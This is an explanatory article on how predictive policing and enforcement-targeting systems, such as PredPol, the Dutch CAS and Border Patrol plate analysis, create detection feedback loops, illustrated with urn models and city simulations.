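# Feedback loops and drift in policing systems that learn from their own enforcement data

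## How enforcement systems learn and where their data come from

Predictive policing uses statistical models to forecast where crime will occur, or who will commit or suffer it, so that police can decide where to patrol and whom to watch. Border agencies, tax offices and welfare departments use similar models to choose which vehicles, travellers or payments to inspect. Most of these models learn from the agency's own records, which depend partly on where its officers went before.

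A model turns past records into a forecast for the next shift, day or week, and commanders send officers to the places or people that rank highest. The officers make stops and arrests, which enter the records alongside calls from the public, and the next forecast uses the enlarged records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, argue that ordinary machine learning suits this setting badly because it takes the data as given, whereas each policing decision affects which data come in next. This cycle becomes a detection loop when patrols produce records that raise the forecast, and the higher forecast brings more patrols. Ensign and colleagues proved that in a simple model such a loop can send nearly all patrols to one area even when crime rates barely differ.

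New records can change a forecast even if nobody retrains the model. Many systems take recent incidents as an input, so a burglary that an officer logs on Monday changes Tuesday's map. Retraining is a slower process in which the agency uses a longer period of data to re-estimate the model's parameters, such as how much weight to give a recent burglary.

### Places, people and checks

Place-based prediction forecasts which locations will see crime. Its best-known product is PredPol, an American program that Los Angeles and other cities bought, which ranks areas afresh each day. The Dutch police built their own, the Crime Anticipation System or CAS. They divided each police team's territory into squares of 125 by 125 metres, according to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, the official Dutch entry for it. For each square they counted the incidents of a given type in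 or near it over 12 weeks, and the known suspects for that type of crime who lived nearby. A logistic regression then turned the counts into a probability. In its simplest form such a model reads

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × incidents + c × suspects

where p is the chance of an incident in the near future and training supplies a, b and c. Staff at each team's information desk compared the resulting map with other police information before they recommended where to send anyone.

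Precobs, a commercial program that German and Swiss police forces have used against burglary, relies on a narrower pattern that criminologists call the near repeat: one burglary is often followed by others nearby soon after. Gerstner (2023) describes its use in Karlsruhe and Stuttgart, where the software issues an alarm when it estimates that an area's burglary risk is higher than usual, and police then respond.

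Person-based prediction ranks individuals. Rienks and Schuilenburg (2020) call it "predictive identification" and note that it may forecast future victims as well as future offenders. They give Chicago as their example. The city's list of people at high risk of shooting someone or being shot became known as the "heat list".

Other systems select vehicles, travellers or transactions for a check. The US Border Patrol runs a large one on American roads. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes a network of cameras that read licence plates and an algorithm that flags cars by origin, destination and route. Driving on back roads, renting a car or making a short trip to the border region can count as suspicious. Agents tip off local police, who find a traffic offence to justify the stop and do not mention the tip. In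 one case, sheriff's deputies held a Houston man at the roadside for more than an hour after an overnight business trip and found nothing.

How often these stops find anything is hard to establish. A former agent told Tau and Burke that he had an 85% success rate in finding contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another sector knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone, and the deputy who stopped the Houston man said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". These are recollections from different places, and no published count supports them. Even a good count would cover only the cars that were stopped, because nobody knows what the others were carrying. Statisticians call outcomes "selective labels" when they are known only for the cases that a system selected for checking.

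### Reported and discovered crime

An incident can enter police records because a victim or witness reported it (reported crime) or because officers were present and found it (discovered crime). Only discovered crime depends directly on where police sent officers based on the last forecast.

The mix of public reports and official detection varies with the offence. Most burglary records start with a call from the public, because victims notice the break-in and usually need a police report for their insurer. Neither party to a drug sale has reason to report it, so a record exists mainly because an officer was there. Fraud can come to light either way. Cardholders notice strange payments, though many tell their bank and never the police. False customs declarations and benefit claims have no individual victim to notice them, so they go unrecorded unless an inspector opens the file.

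Ensign and colleagues put the distinction into a short expression. Let d be the rate at which visiting officers discover incidents in an area, r the rate at which residents report them, and w the weight of discovered incidents in the data, between 0 and 1. On a day when officers visit, the area adds records at a rate of

w × d + (1 − w) × r

and on a day when they stay away it adds only (1 − w) × r. For burglary w is small, and the area goes on producing data whether or not a patrol comes. For drug offences w is close to 1, so an area without patrols sends in almost nothing, however much dealing goes on there.

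By this measure CAS was among the safer designs. The Dutch justice minister, van Weel (2026), told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’* that its data came from reports by citizens and businesses, along with neighbourhood statistics on income, age and household type until 2022. In Amsterdam, where the system began, the police were most concerned with crimes that have victims. Willems, in *CAS Crime anticipation system*, lists 8,257 domestic burglaries, 2,358 muggings and 276 robberies for 2013. But the Algorithm Register also lists known suspects living nearby as an input, and suspects become known only after police identify them. Earlier police work could therefore raise a square's score even if every incident counted came from a victim.

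Reported crime does not measure crime itself either. People who distrust the police, or have no insurance to claim on, report less. The Register lists the reliance on citizens' reports as a disadvantage of CAS, since a lack of reports need not mean that an area needs no police. The usual outside check is a victimisation survey, in which a random sample of people say what crimes they suffered, whether or not they had told anyone.

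### PredPol's formula

PredPol borrows its mathematics from the study of earthquakes. A shock makes further shocks nearby more likely for a while, and its designers treated crime the same way. For a single area, the predicted rate of incidents at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

μ is the area's background rate. The sum runs over every past incident i in the area, and tᵢ is the time of incident i. Each incident initially adds θω to the rate, and this addition decays at speed ω. Over all future time the addition totals θ, so θ is the average number of follow-on incidents per incident in the model. The designers estimate μ, θ and ω by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing which past incidents were aftershocks and re-fitting the parameters to that guess.

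In an invented example, the background rate is 0.05 incidents a day, θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1 per day, so an incident's influence halves about every seven days. If the area had incidents 2, 5 and 20 days ago, they add 0.0246, 0.0182 and 0.0041 to the daily rate. The predicted rate is then about 0.097 incidents a day, nearly double the background, and the oldest incident adds little to it.

Suppose a second area has exactly the same history, and a patrol goes only to the first, where officers see an offence and log it. By the next day the older incidents count for slightly less, and the forecast for the area without a patrol is 0.092. In the patrolled area, the new record adds 0.027 and brings the forecast to 0.120, about 29% higher, though offending in the two areas may have been identical. If no further record follows, the gap shrinks to almost nothing within a month, so a lasting difference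 needs repeated visits, which the higher forecast makes more likely.

PredPol's formula has no term for whether an officer was present. It also leaves out demographics and arrest histories, which its defenders could fairly count in its favour, but the missing patrol term matters more here. Ensign and colleagues conclude that PredPol predicts where incidents will be reported or discovered rather than where crime will happen.

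### When the pattern changes

Every model of this kind relies on the future resembling the data it learned from. Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between the inputs x and the outcome y, so that the probability of y given x is no longer what it was during training. This makes the model's predictions worse. Suppose PredPol's θ was estimated from years in which burglars returned to the same street within days. If burglars start to spread their break-ins across the city, each burglary will still raise the forecast for its own street, and officers will wait there even though a repeat is no longer likely.

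Drift can go unnoticed for a long time. The Dutch police had a tool, since dropped, that predicted who would use violence. Privacy Web's *Politie stopt met algoritme* reports that the criminologist Marc Schuilenburg complained that the tool's risk factors were ten years old and that nobody had reviewed them since.

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent data. In policing, recent patrols help produce those data, so an agency that retrains often to keep up with changes in offenders' behavior also feeds the effects of its own deployments back into the model sooner.

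Some drift has causes unrelated to policing, such as a new housing estate or a drug falling out of fashion. Other drift is a response to enforcement, which some offenders understand much better than others. An opportunist who sees a patrol car and decides not to steal a bicycle is reacting only to that patrol. A street dealer who works the same blocks for years learns when shifts change and which corners the police favour. Organised smugglers have money at stake on every trip and the means to study the system itself, such as by posting lookouts or sending a low-value load down a new road to test whether it is stopped. In response to enforcement, a crime may not happen at all (deterrence) or may move to another place, time or method (displacement), and the police records for the original location can look the same in both cases.

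The Border Patrol clearly expects such opponents. A former official told Tau and Burke that the agency's analysis of routes included whether drivers were deliberately avoiding its checkpoints, so avoiding a checkpoint became grounds for further checks. Someone who avoids checkpoints only because they dislike them will match that pattern too. When the reporters asked Texas authorities for records of the programme, the Border Patrol's parent agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), objected that releasing them would help people to "avoid detection".

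### What is in use in late 2026

Police have abandoned several of the systems that made predictive policing famous. Chicago shut down its heat list in 2019. Los Angeles gave up PredPol during the coronavirus pandemic. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* reports that the city's police chief cited the cost, while campaigners credited their own protests. According to AlgorithmWatch CH, the Swiss canton of Basel-Landschaft has not used Precobs since 2020 because it no longer met the canton's increased requirements for crime analysis.

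In 2019 the Netherlands became the first country to deploy predictive policing nationwide, with CAS, according to the article *Predictive policing*. The article also recounts how the government abandoned SyRI, a system for predicting who would commit fraud, after a court in The Hague found in 2020 that it violated the right to privacy. The police phased out CAS from 1 December 2025. Van Weel explained that the criteria set for it no longer met current standards, that its exact operational value was unclear, and that repairing it would take more effort than it was worth. None of these authorities gave a detection loop as the reason for stopping, so the closures provide little evidence about whether one had formed.

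Britain is moving the other way. In February 2025, Amnesty International UK counted at least 33 police forces that had used prediction tools, 32 of them for places and 11 for individuals. That August, the UK government's *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* announced an interactive crime map of England and Wales, due to be fully operational by 2030. The map is meant to combine data from police, councils and social services, including criminal records and the behaviour of known offenders. Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026) describes the map's second phase, which is meant to show, street by street, where thefts, crimes against shops, anti-social behaviour, knife offences and violence against women and girls cluster.

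In April 2026 the Home Office shared with police a map of knife crime in cells of 0.1 square kilometres. The UK government's *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations* promises over £26 million to the 27 forces whose areas account for 90% of such crime. This is hot spots policing, which concentrates police on the small places where most recorded crime occurs and needs no learning system. The money pays for patrols, live facial recognition and knife arches (walk-through metal detectors). If forces record the knives found by arches as knife crime and a later version of the map counts them, the cells with arches will look worse than before even if knife carrying there has not changed.

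Elsewhere in Europe, researchers for the civil liberties group Statewatch found place-based and person-based systems in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain, according to a summary by Wahl (2025), *Comparative Report Calls for Ban on "Predictive Policing" Systems*. In Switzerland, Digitale Gesellschaft's *«Minority Report» in Zürich* (2026) announced a challenge to a Zurich police law before the federal court. The campaign group says the law has police use opaque AI systems to merge personal data and derive probabilities about individuals.

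The newest disclosures in the United States concern federal agencies. In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed that the Border Patrol's Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams analyse financial activity and other data and send local police after drivers not suspected of a specific crime. The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data* recounts the case that exposed the teams. An agent attached to a team in the Spokane sector told the Montana Highway Patrol that a driver's finances resembled those of drug traffickers, and a patrolman stopped the man for an obstructed licence plate. He was carrying cannabis products home from his job at a licensed farm in California, and was later charged with driving under the influence. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial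 Data* notes that reporters have traced teams to two of the Border Patrol's 20 sectors, and that its parent agency, CBP, declined to say whether there are more. CBP has also refused to say how it obtained the financial records, according to *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, an analysis by the privacy group EPIC.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has a tool called ELITE, built by the company Palantir. The Department of Homeland Security describes it as a source of cleaned-up address data. But *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) cites press reports and officers' sworn testimony that ICE uses it to find both individuals and "target rich" areas, where the agency believes many people with an immigration connection live.

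To understand any feedback loop in these federal systems, outsiders would need to know whether anyone records a search that finds nothing, and whether that result lowers the score of the next driver with the same pattern. They cannot tell, because CBP will not discuss its methods, data sources or targeting criteria.

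## How patrols produce the records that call for more patrols

Searches that find nothing are easy to leave out of a database, and omitting them can start a detection loop. Suppose officers spend nine days in ten in one area and one day in ten in another, and crime is equally common in both. They will log about nine times as many incidents in the area they visit more. A model that only counts incidents will rate that area nine times as bad, and its forecast will call for the same uneven patrols that produced the counts. Dividing incidents by visits would show that the areas are alike, but police can only do this if they also record the visits that found nothing.

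### The urn

Ensign and colleagues reduced this process to a model simple enough to solve exactly. A city has two areas, A and B, and one officer. An urn holds one ball for each incident on record, red for area A and black for area B. Every morning the model draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the officer spends the day in the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added to the urn; otherwise the urn stays the same.

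With six red balls and four black ones in the urn, the officer has a 60% chance of going to A. If the officer finds crime there, the urn then has seven red balls out of eleven, and the chance of going back to A the next day rises to 64%. The share of red balls is both the model's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A.

The database keeps only a count for each area, with no dates or types of offence. Crime rates stay the same whatever the police do. In the simplest version, all records come from crime the officer discovers. The officer finds crime at its true rate, so if a crime happens in area A on 10% of days, the officer finds one on 10% of visits there. Ensign and colleagues call this assumption generous and make it deliberately to show that the loop goes wrong even when officers observe accurately.

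They judge the result by whether each area's share of the police matches its share of the crime. They reason that if a city had exactly enough officers to stop all its crime, this deployment would stop all of it. Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, ask instead that a person who commits a crime run the same risk of arrest in every district. If officers stop people at random, that goal requires patrols in proportion to population, regardless of crime rates. The shares called "correct" below are correct only by the first standard, police in proportion to crime.

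### Equal crime rates

Suppose both areas have the same crime rate. Empty visits change nothing, so only the days with a find matter. On those days the chance that the new ball is red equals the current share of red balls, x. With N balls in the urn, the expected share after the find is

x × (Nx + 1)/(N + 1) + (1 − x) × Nx/(N + 1) = x

The expected share x tomorrow always equals today's share, so nothing pulls it towards the true value of one half. It eventually settles because each new ball changes it less as the urn fills up.

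Where it stops is a matter of chance. Renlund (2010), in *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*, restates the classical result that the long-run share is a random draw from a Beta distribution. If the urn starts with m red and n black balls and each find adds one ball, the probability density at x is proportional to

x^(m − 1) × (1 − x)^(n − 1)

The proof relies on the fact that the order of the finds does not affect their probability. Starting from one ball of each colour, the chance of adding red, red and black in that order is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The chance of adding red, black and red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) shows that the colours therefore arrive exactly as if someone had picked a biased coin at random on the first day and kept tossing it. The coin's bias follows the Beta distribution.

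With one starting ball of each colour, either colour's long-run share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%. In one city out of five, one of two identical areas would therefore end up with more than 90% of the patrols.

Starting from a long history of records leaves much less to chance, but it makes any bias in those records permanent. Ensign and colleagues took their numbers from data on drug crime in Oakland, California, that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for a simulation. The region with the most recorded incidents, Top1, had 609, and the next, Top2, had 379. If the two regions had equal crime, patrols should be split evenly, but an urn that started from these records would settle at sending about 62% of patrols to Top1, give or take 1.5 percentage points (one standard deviation, calculated here).

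### Unequal crime rates

Now let a visit to A find crime with probability a, and a visit to B with probability b. The chance that the next new ball is red is

xa / (xa + (1 − x)b)

If a is 10%, b is 11% and the urn is evenly split, 47.6% of the new balls are red on average. The new balls have a higher red share than the urn only if A has more crime. Here A has less, so on average each addition lowers the urn's red share a little. The officer then goes to A less often, and the next additions contain an even smaller share of red balls.

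Renlund calls the average direction of movement the drift. In this urn it is

(a − b) × x × (1 − x)

which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. His theorem says that the share settles at a point where the drift is zero and slopes downward, so that a small departure in either direction brings a push back. When B has more crime, that point is x = 0. In the long run all patrols go to B, although by the proportional standard it should get only 52.4% of them.

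This is runaway feedback, a detection loop that ends up sending nearly all patrols to one area. It happens in the urn when all the data are discovered crime and the model counts finds without adjusting for the number of visits. Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the second condition by discarding some of the finds from the area that officers visit more. The difference between the true crime rates determines which area gets the patrols, but the size of that difference doesn't affect how uneven the final split is.

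The size of the difference in rates affects how long the higher-rate area takes to draw nearly all the patrols, and the popular example of 10% in A against 11% in B is less alarming when that time is considered. On the average path, A's records grow in proportion to B's records raised to the power a/b, here 10/11. Suppose each area starts with 10 records. By this report's calculation, B's records must grow about 86-fold before B gets 60% of the patrols, which takes one officer making one visit a day about 37 years. For B to get 90%, its records would have to grow 31 billion-fold. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, adds that records from the losing area never stop coming in, even though their share tends to zero. With rates this close, the practical danger within any police career is that a chance imbalance in the early records persists, as it does with equal rates.

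Patrols converge on one area faster when the difference between areas is larger, and also when the system learns only from recent data. PredPol trains on a limited window of recent data, which Ensign and colleagues imitated by letting each ball vanish with a probability of 1% per day. For Oakland they used estimates of daily drug-use incidents, 3.69 in Top1 and 2.82 in Top2. These are counts rather than probabilities, so a visit now adds about three balls on average. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on Top1. They report similar results when balls never vanish. The eventual outcome is the same, but convergence is slower. On the average path calculated here, Top1's share after 1,000 days is about 94% with vanishing balls and only 70% without them. An agency that drops old data to keep its model current therefore also speeds up a runaway.

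### Adding reported crime

Few police databases hold only discovered crime. Let w again be the weight of discovered crime in the data, and assume, as Ensign and colleagues do, that residents also report crime at its true rate. If s = a/(a + b) is A's true share of crime, the drift becomes

w(a − b)x(1 − x) + (1 − w)(a + b)(s − x)

The part with w pushes patrols towards the area with more crime, as before. This effect weakens when patrols are very lopsided, because there are few visits left to shift. The rest comes from residents' reports and pulls patrols back towards s, more strongly the further away they are. The patrol share settles where these two effects cancel. That condition is a quadratic equation in x, which has exactly one root between 0 and 1 as long as some reported crime enters the data, and that root is stable.

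For Oakland, with a = 3.69, b = 2.82 and equal weights, the equation simplifies to

0.87x² + 5.64x − 3.69 = 0

and its roots are 0.599 and −7.08. (The solution printed in the paper takes the root with the minus sign, which is right when B has more crime. Here A has more, and the minus sign would give −7.08, which cannot be a share of anything.) Top1 therefore ends up with 59.9% of the patrols, against a proportional share of 56.7%.

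The table gives the results for other weights, calculated here from the same equation. Its middle column shows the share of new records that officers discovered, which is different from w. Reports come from two areas and discoveries from only one, so at equal weights a third of new records are discoveries.

| Weight of discovered crime (w) | Discovered crime as a share of new records | Long-run share of patrols in Top1 |
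|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 15% | 57.8% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 59.9% |
| 0.75 | 61% | 65.7% |
| 0.9 | 83% | 77.6% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 96.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Reported crime strongly dampens the feedback loop. Even when officers discover 61% of the incidents on file, Top1 gets only nine percentage points more than its proportional share of patrols. The loop comes close to a true runaway only when officers discover nearly all the incidents in the database.

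The row that applies depends on the offence. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses account for around 80% of the crimes reported to police, and police at the scene for about 6%. If 6% of new records were discoveries, Top1 would settle at 57.1% of patrols, an error nobody would notice. A system that forecasts drug offences belongs near the bottom of the table. For many commercial products the row is unknown because, as Elzayn and colleagues note, the software is often proprietary and it is unclear whether vendors train it on arrests or emergency calls.

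Reported crime also keeps the starting records from determining the long-run forecast. If the two areas have equal crime, the push disappears and the pull brings the patrols to an even split, so even a little accurate reporting eventually replaces the random split given by the Beta distribution. In Oakland, Ensign and colleagues also compared Top1, which had 609 recorded incidents, with a randomly chosen region that had only 7, although estimated drug use in Top1 was just 1.6 times as high. At equal weights, the urn would correct most of that imbalance and settle at 65.9% for Top1, compared with a proportional share of 61.0%.

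But the correction can be slow. With equal crime rates and w = 0.5, the database must grow about threefold to halve a bias in the starting records. With w = 0.9, it must grow about 45-fold. A police force may replace the software several times before that happens.

Ensign and colleagues interpret the same equation more pessimistically. They argue that feedback is harmless only if the police practically ignore discovered crime, or if the areas have similar crime rates, in which case there is little point in forecasting. Reports never remove the distortion completely, but at equal weights the excess over the proportional share stays below about 7.5 percentage points for every possible pair of crime rates, peaking where one area has roughly three times as much crime as the other. A police chief might accept an error of that size, given how uncertain the crime rates already are. The paper's warning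 applies most to systems that learn mainly from arrests and stops.

### Sending officers only to the top-ranked areas

All of these results depend on a mild rule for sending out patrols. In the urn model, an area with 40% of the records gets 40% of the visits. PredPol instead sends officers to the areas it ranks highest, although Ensign and colleagues simulated it with a weighted coin toss between two areas.

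If the officer always goes to the area with more records, instead of one drawn from the urn, and again only discovered crime counts, a lead of one record becomes permanent. Area A has 11 records and a crime rate of 10%, while area B has 10 records and a crime rate of 11%. The officer goes to A every day, and B can never catch up because nobody goes there to find crime. The urn's proportional rule would at least have favoured B, the area with more crime, in the end. *FairSense* (2025) points out that a short-lived rise in crime or a single inaccurate forecast can easily create a lead like A's.

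Other rules fall between proportional allocation and sending everyone to the top-ranked area. Franchini uses a formula in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its count raised to a power q. Setting q = 1 gives the proportional rule, and a very large q amounts to sending everyone to the top-ranked area. *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018) describes the case of two or more bins that differ only in how many balls they hold. If q is above 1, one bin eventually receives every new ball. When crime rates differ as well, the area that ends up with the patrols depends on both the rates and the records. With Oakland's rates and q = 2, the tipping point calculated here is 43% of the records. If Top1 holds less than that, patrols will tend to abandon it, even though it has more crime.

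When q is below 1, the loop settles down. Suppose the officer visits the areas in proportion to the square roots of their records, and let R be the ratio of red balls to black. Visits to A and B are then in the ratio √R, and new balls arrive in the ratio (a/b) × √R. The urn is in balance when this ratio equals R, so √R = a/b. Since √R is also the ratio of visits, patrols end up exactly in proportion to crime, even though every record is a discovery. The proportional rule, q = 1, lies on the border between loops that settle down and loops in which one area ends up with all the patrols.

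The top-ranked rule also cancels most of the benefit of reported crime. Suppose the officer is in A every day. A's file then grows at a rate of a, while B's grows only through residents' reports, at (1 − w)b. The officer stays in A for ever if

a > (1 − w)b

If A is Oakland's Top2, which has less crime, and B is Top1, the condition holds whenever w is above 0.24. At equal weights, Top2 would add 2.82 records a day and Top1 only 1.85, so Top2 would keep every patrol once it was ahead. Under the proportional rule, the same data gave Top1 59.9% of patrols. A high proportion of reported crime is therefore reassuring only if we also know how commanders turn the forecast into patrols.

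### What the model leaves out

The urn model assumes that policing does not affect crime. If patrols deter crime, they also reduce what officers can find, which counteracts the feedback loop. Suppose that patrolling an area every day cuts its crime by a certain percentage, and that less frequent patrols cut it proportionally less. When the model uses Oakland's rates and counts only crime that officers discover, Top1 ends up with all the patrols only if the cut from daily patrols is below 24%. With a cut of 30%, Top1's share of patrols settles at 88%, where the remaining crime in the two regions is equal (the 24% and 88% figures are calculated here).

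Crime may also move. *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* (2026) simulates burglary hot spots that shift when police arrive. Patrols that stayed at the original hot spots reduced average crime to about 1.2 on the model's scale, but new hot spots formed in places they did not cover. Recalculating the deployment at every step reduced average crime to 0.92 and left no hot spots, but it required complete crime data in real time. With delayed data, police suppressed one hot spot but arrived too late to stop the next. If crime moves this way, there is no fixed ranking of areas for an urn model to learn.

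Real cities also have hundreds of areas, not two. Ensign and colleagues expect the problem to carry over but warn of technical difficulties when each area has only a small chance of a visit. *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (2024) proves that a family of urns, including the discovered-only one, converges for any finite number of colours (here, areas) and for random additions. On the average path, each area's records grow as a power of the records in the area with the most crime. The exponent is the area's crime rate divided by the highest rate, so the area with the most crime still ends up with nearly all the records. But a single officer covering hundreds of map squares visits each so rarely that this could take even longer than with two.

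A more serious omission is unequal reporting, because the dampening in the table depends on residents everywhere reporting crime at its true rate. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) points to distrust of the police and neighbourhood poverty as reasons they may not. One study linked poverty to a lower willingness to report, though later work found this only among men. If residents of Top1 report half as much of their crime as residents of Top2, then at equal weights Top1 settles at 44% of the patrols, about 13 points below its proportional share. The loop on its own had put Top1 only 3 points above that share. With the same unequal reporting but no discovered crime in the data, Top1 would get 40%. The crime that officers discover partly makes up for the missing reports, so an agency that removed all of it to break the loop could make its forecast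 worse.

Officers also decide what to look for and what to write down, and the urn model is updated with the crime they find rather than all the crime that occurs. Suppose one area has a crime rate of 11% and another has a rate of 10%. If officers overlook one incident in ten in the first area and none in the second, they find crime on 9.9% of visits to the first and 10% of visits to the second. If the data include only discovered crime, all patrols eventually go to the second area, even though it has less crime.

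Officers who rarely make arrests weaken the feedback loop because they add little data to it. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) found that officers on hot spot patrols in Pittsburgh made very few arrests and that arrests for commonly over-policed offences did not rise. Those patrols would have had little effect on a model trained on arrests.

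## What simulations on city data show

Researchers simulate a detection loop across a whole city by running forecasting software on a map, using a rule to decide which crimes the resulting patrols would record, and feeding those records back into the software. They repeat this for hundreds of simulated days. Deciding which crimes to include is hard because no city has a complete list of its crimes. Some researchers estimate the missing crimes from surveys, others invent them, and others treat police records as complete.

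### Drug arrests in Oakland

Kristian Lum and William Isaac carried out the best-known study of this kind, *To predict and serve?* (2016), on drug crime in Oakland. They built a synthetic population, a set of artificial residents matching the city's demographics, and used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many people used drugs in each square of the map. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city and mostly followed population density. Drug arrests in 2010, however, were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white and poor areas that had about 200 times as many arrests as areas outside these clusters.

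Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on police drug records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each grid square. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all groups.

These figures involve no feedback, though people often cite them as evidence of a feedback loop. The algorithm used the real crime records, which the simulated patrols did not change. Lum and Isaac tested feedback separately by adding 20% to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent police, then using the enlarged records in the next day's forecast. Compared with the run on the original data, the gap between the predicted crime rates in flagged places and elsewhere kept widening. The 20% was an assumption about how many more crimes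 officers would find if they had reason to look for them.

The 200-fold gap may also overstate how unevenly police searched for drug crime. The survey counts people who use drugs, mostly in private, while many arrests are for dealing or for using drugs in the street. If street dealing was concentrated in the two clusters, some of the gap reflects a real difference in how much drug crime officers could see.

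### When victims do not report

PredPol responded to the Oakland study by saying that it uses neither drug offences nor arrests. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) assumed this was true and studied what happens when a forecast learns only from victims' reports, in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*.

One simulation used a 2014 survey by the chamber of commerce in Bogotá, Colombia, which asked about 10,000 residents whether they had been victims of crime that year and whether they had told the police. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% had been victims, and 13% to 33% of the victims had reported it. The researchers generated six years of crimes to match these rates, deleted the ones that victims would not have reported, and trained a model close to PredPol's on about four years of what was left. On each of 189 later days, they picked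 the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest forecasts, about 5.7% of the city. They repeated the whole simulation 50 times.

Usaquén had the highest share of residents who were crime victims of any district and the lowest reporting rate. The model predicted only 20% of the actual number of hot spots there, but 126% of the actual number in Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime. The results differed because, according to the survey figures, Kennedy had about 1.6 times as many victims as Usaquén but 3.4 times as many who went to the police (calculated here from the populations and rates). To be predicted as a hot spot, a square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed on average 2.7 times as much actual crime as a square in Kennedy.

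A simple moving average of past counts made similar errors, so the problem came from the reports rather than the earthquake formula. Akpinar and colleagues also tried dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate. Most districts then got about the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares, because there were too few reports to show reliably which squares had the most crime.

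Patrols in this simulation neither discover nor deter crime, so the error does not compound as it does in a detection loop. A forecast that relies on victims' reports avoids that loop but can still be inaccurate.

It is also hard to predict which neighbourhoods will lose out. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which police learned of 44% of assaults where both offender and victim were Black, against 25% to 33% for other racial pairs, although one might expect Black neighbourhoods in the United States to report the least. Police can then distort the data further when they decide which complaints to record. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* gives the example of Kensington, where police readily recorded middle-class complaints and tended to reject those of white working-class residents, while racially mixed communities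 were less willing to report.

### Hot spots that start by chance

For *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) tested how much inequality a feedback loop can produce when there is little or none to begin with. It simulated a city with about 200 crimes a month, at first with only two districts and equal crime in both. When patrols followed each district's share of the records, a starting split of 20% and 80% stayed the same, much as in the urn model. FRA then replaced this rule with naive Bayes, a basic machine learning classifier that uses past data to estimate how likely each outcome is. From the same starting split, all patrols were in the second district after about 40 weeks.

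The classifier also produced a runaway feedback loop from an even start. In ten runs, all the patrols ended up in one district five times and in the other five times, so chance decided which district got them. Some runs took 75 weeks and one took more than 400. Logistic regression, the type of model behind the Dutch CAS, behaved the same way. FRA attributes this to the tendency of such models to respond too strongly to random differences in their training data. They seem to act like an allocation rule with q above 1, which turns a small lead in records into a larger lead in patrols.

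As in the urn, the simple rule also ran away when crime rates differed, provided that residents reported about 10% of crimes or none.

FRA's other simulation resembled PredPol more closely. It divided a city into 25 areas, forecast crime with the earthquake formula and sent five times as many police to each of the five areas with the highest forecasts as to any other. True crime was the same everywhere, but five areas began with more recorded crime (50% more according to the main text, twice as much according to the annex). After a simulated year, the forecasts for those five had risen and the rest had fallen, and the pattern held through the second year.

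The researchers also ran a simulation that started from accurate records, based on car thefts in Berlin in 2019. After a year, the forecasts for the worst areas were still too high, both on the small grid and across all 138 Berlin subdistricts. Such a system sends police to the right places, at least at the start. It does harm when a commander uses the forecast to judge how much worse those places are, or when thieves move elsewhere and the inflated scores keep patrols where they were. FRA found that more reporting by victims and mathematical limits on extreme forecasts both weakened the feedback loops in its simulations.

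Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, scattered crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 squares, so every square had the same underlying risk. In their basic setting, a crime had a 30% chance of being recorded without extra police attention. That chance rose with the square's forecast and peaked in squares whose forecast was at least two standard deviations above the average. The feedback loop was visible by day 10, and by day 48 the squares had separated into a heavily policed group and a neglected one.

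Simulations by Chapman and colleagues suggest that PredPol's formula turns chance differences in crime into hot spots only when patrols add records. When they removed recording by police, the formula correctly treated nearly all the random crime as background. The squares also failed to separate when patrols added little to a high background rate of recording. This finding is narrower than the paper's conclusion that the choice of model can create a biased loop without any bias in the data.

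Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, give the fixed number of patrol slots as another explanation. If ten areas get patrols, ten areas will stand out even if the model ranks all areas equally. They describe Chapman's simulation as sending police to the ten top-ranked regions, whereas Chapman and colleagues describe the graded rule above. The objection still applies, because the graded rule compares each square with the average, and some squares are always above it. But a shortage of patrols explains only why some squares get more attention on a given day. If crime were random and patrols added no records, the top-ranked squares would change as old incidents lost their weight, so the same squares can stay on top only if patrols add to those squares' records.

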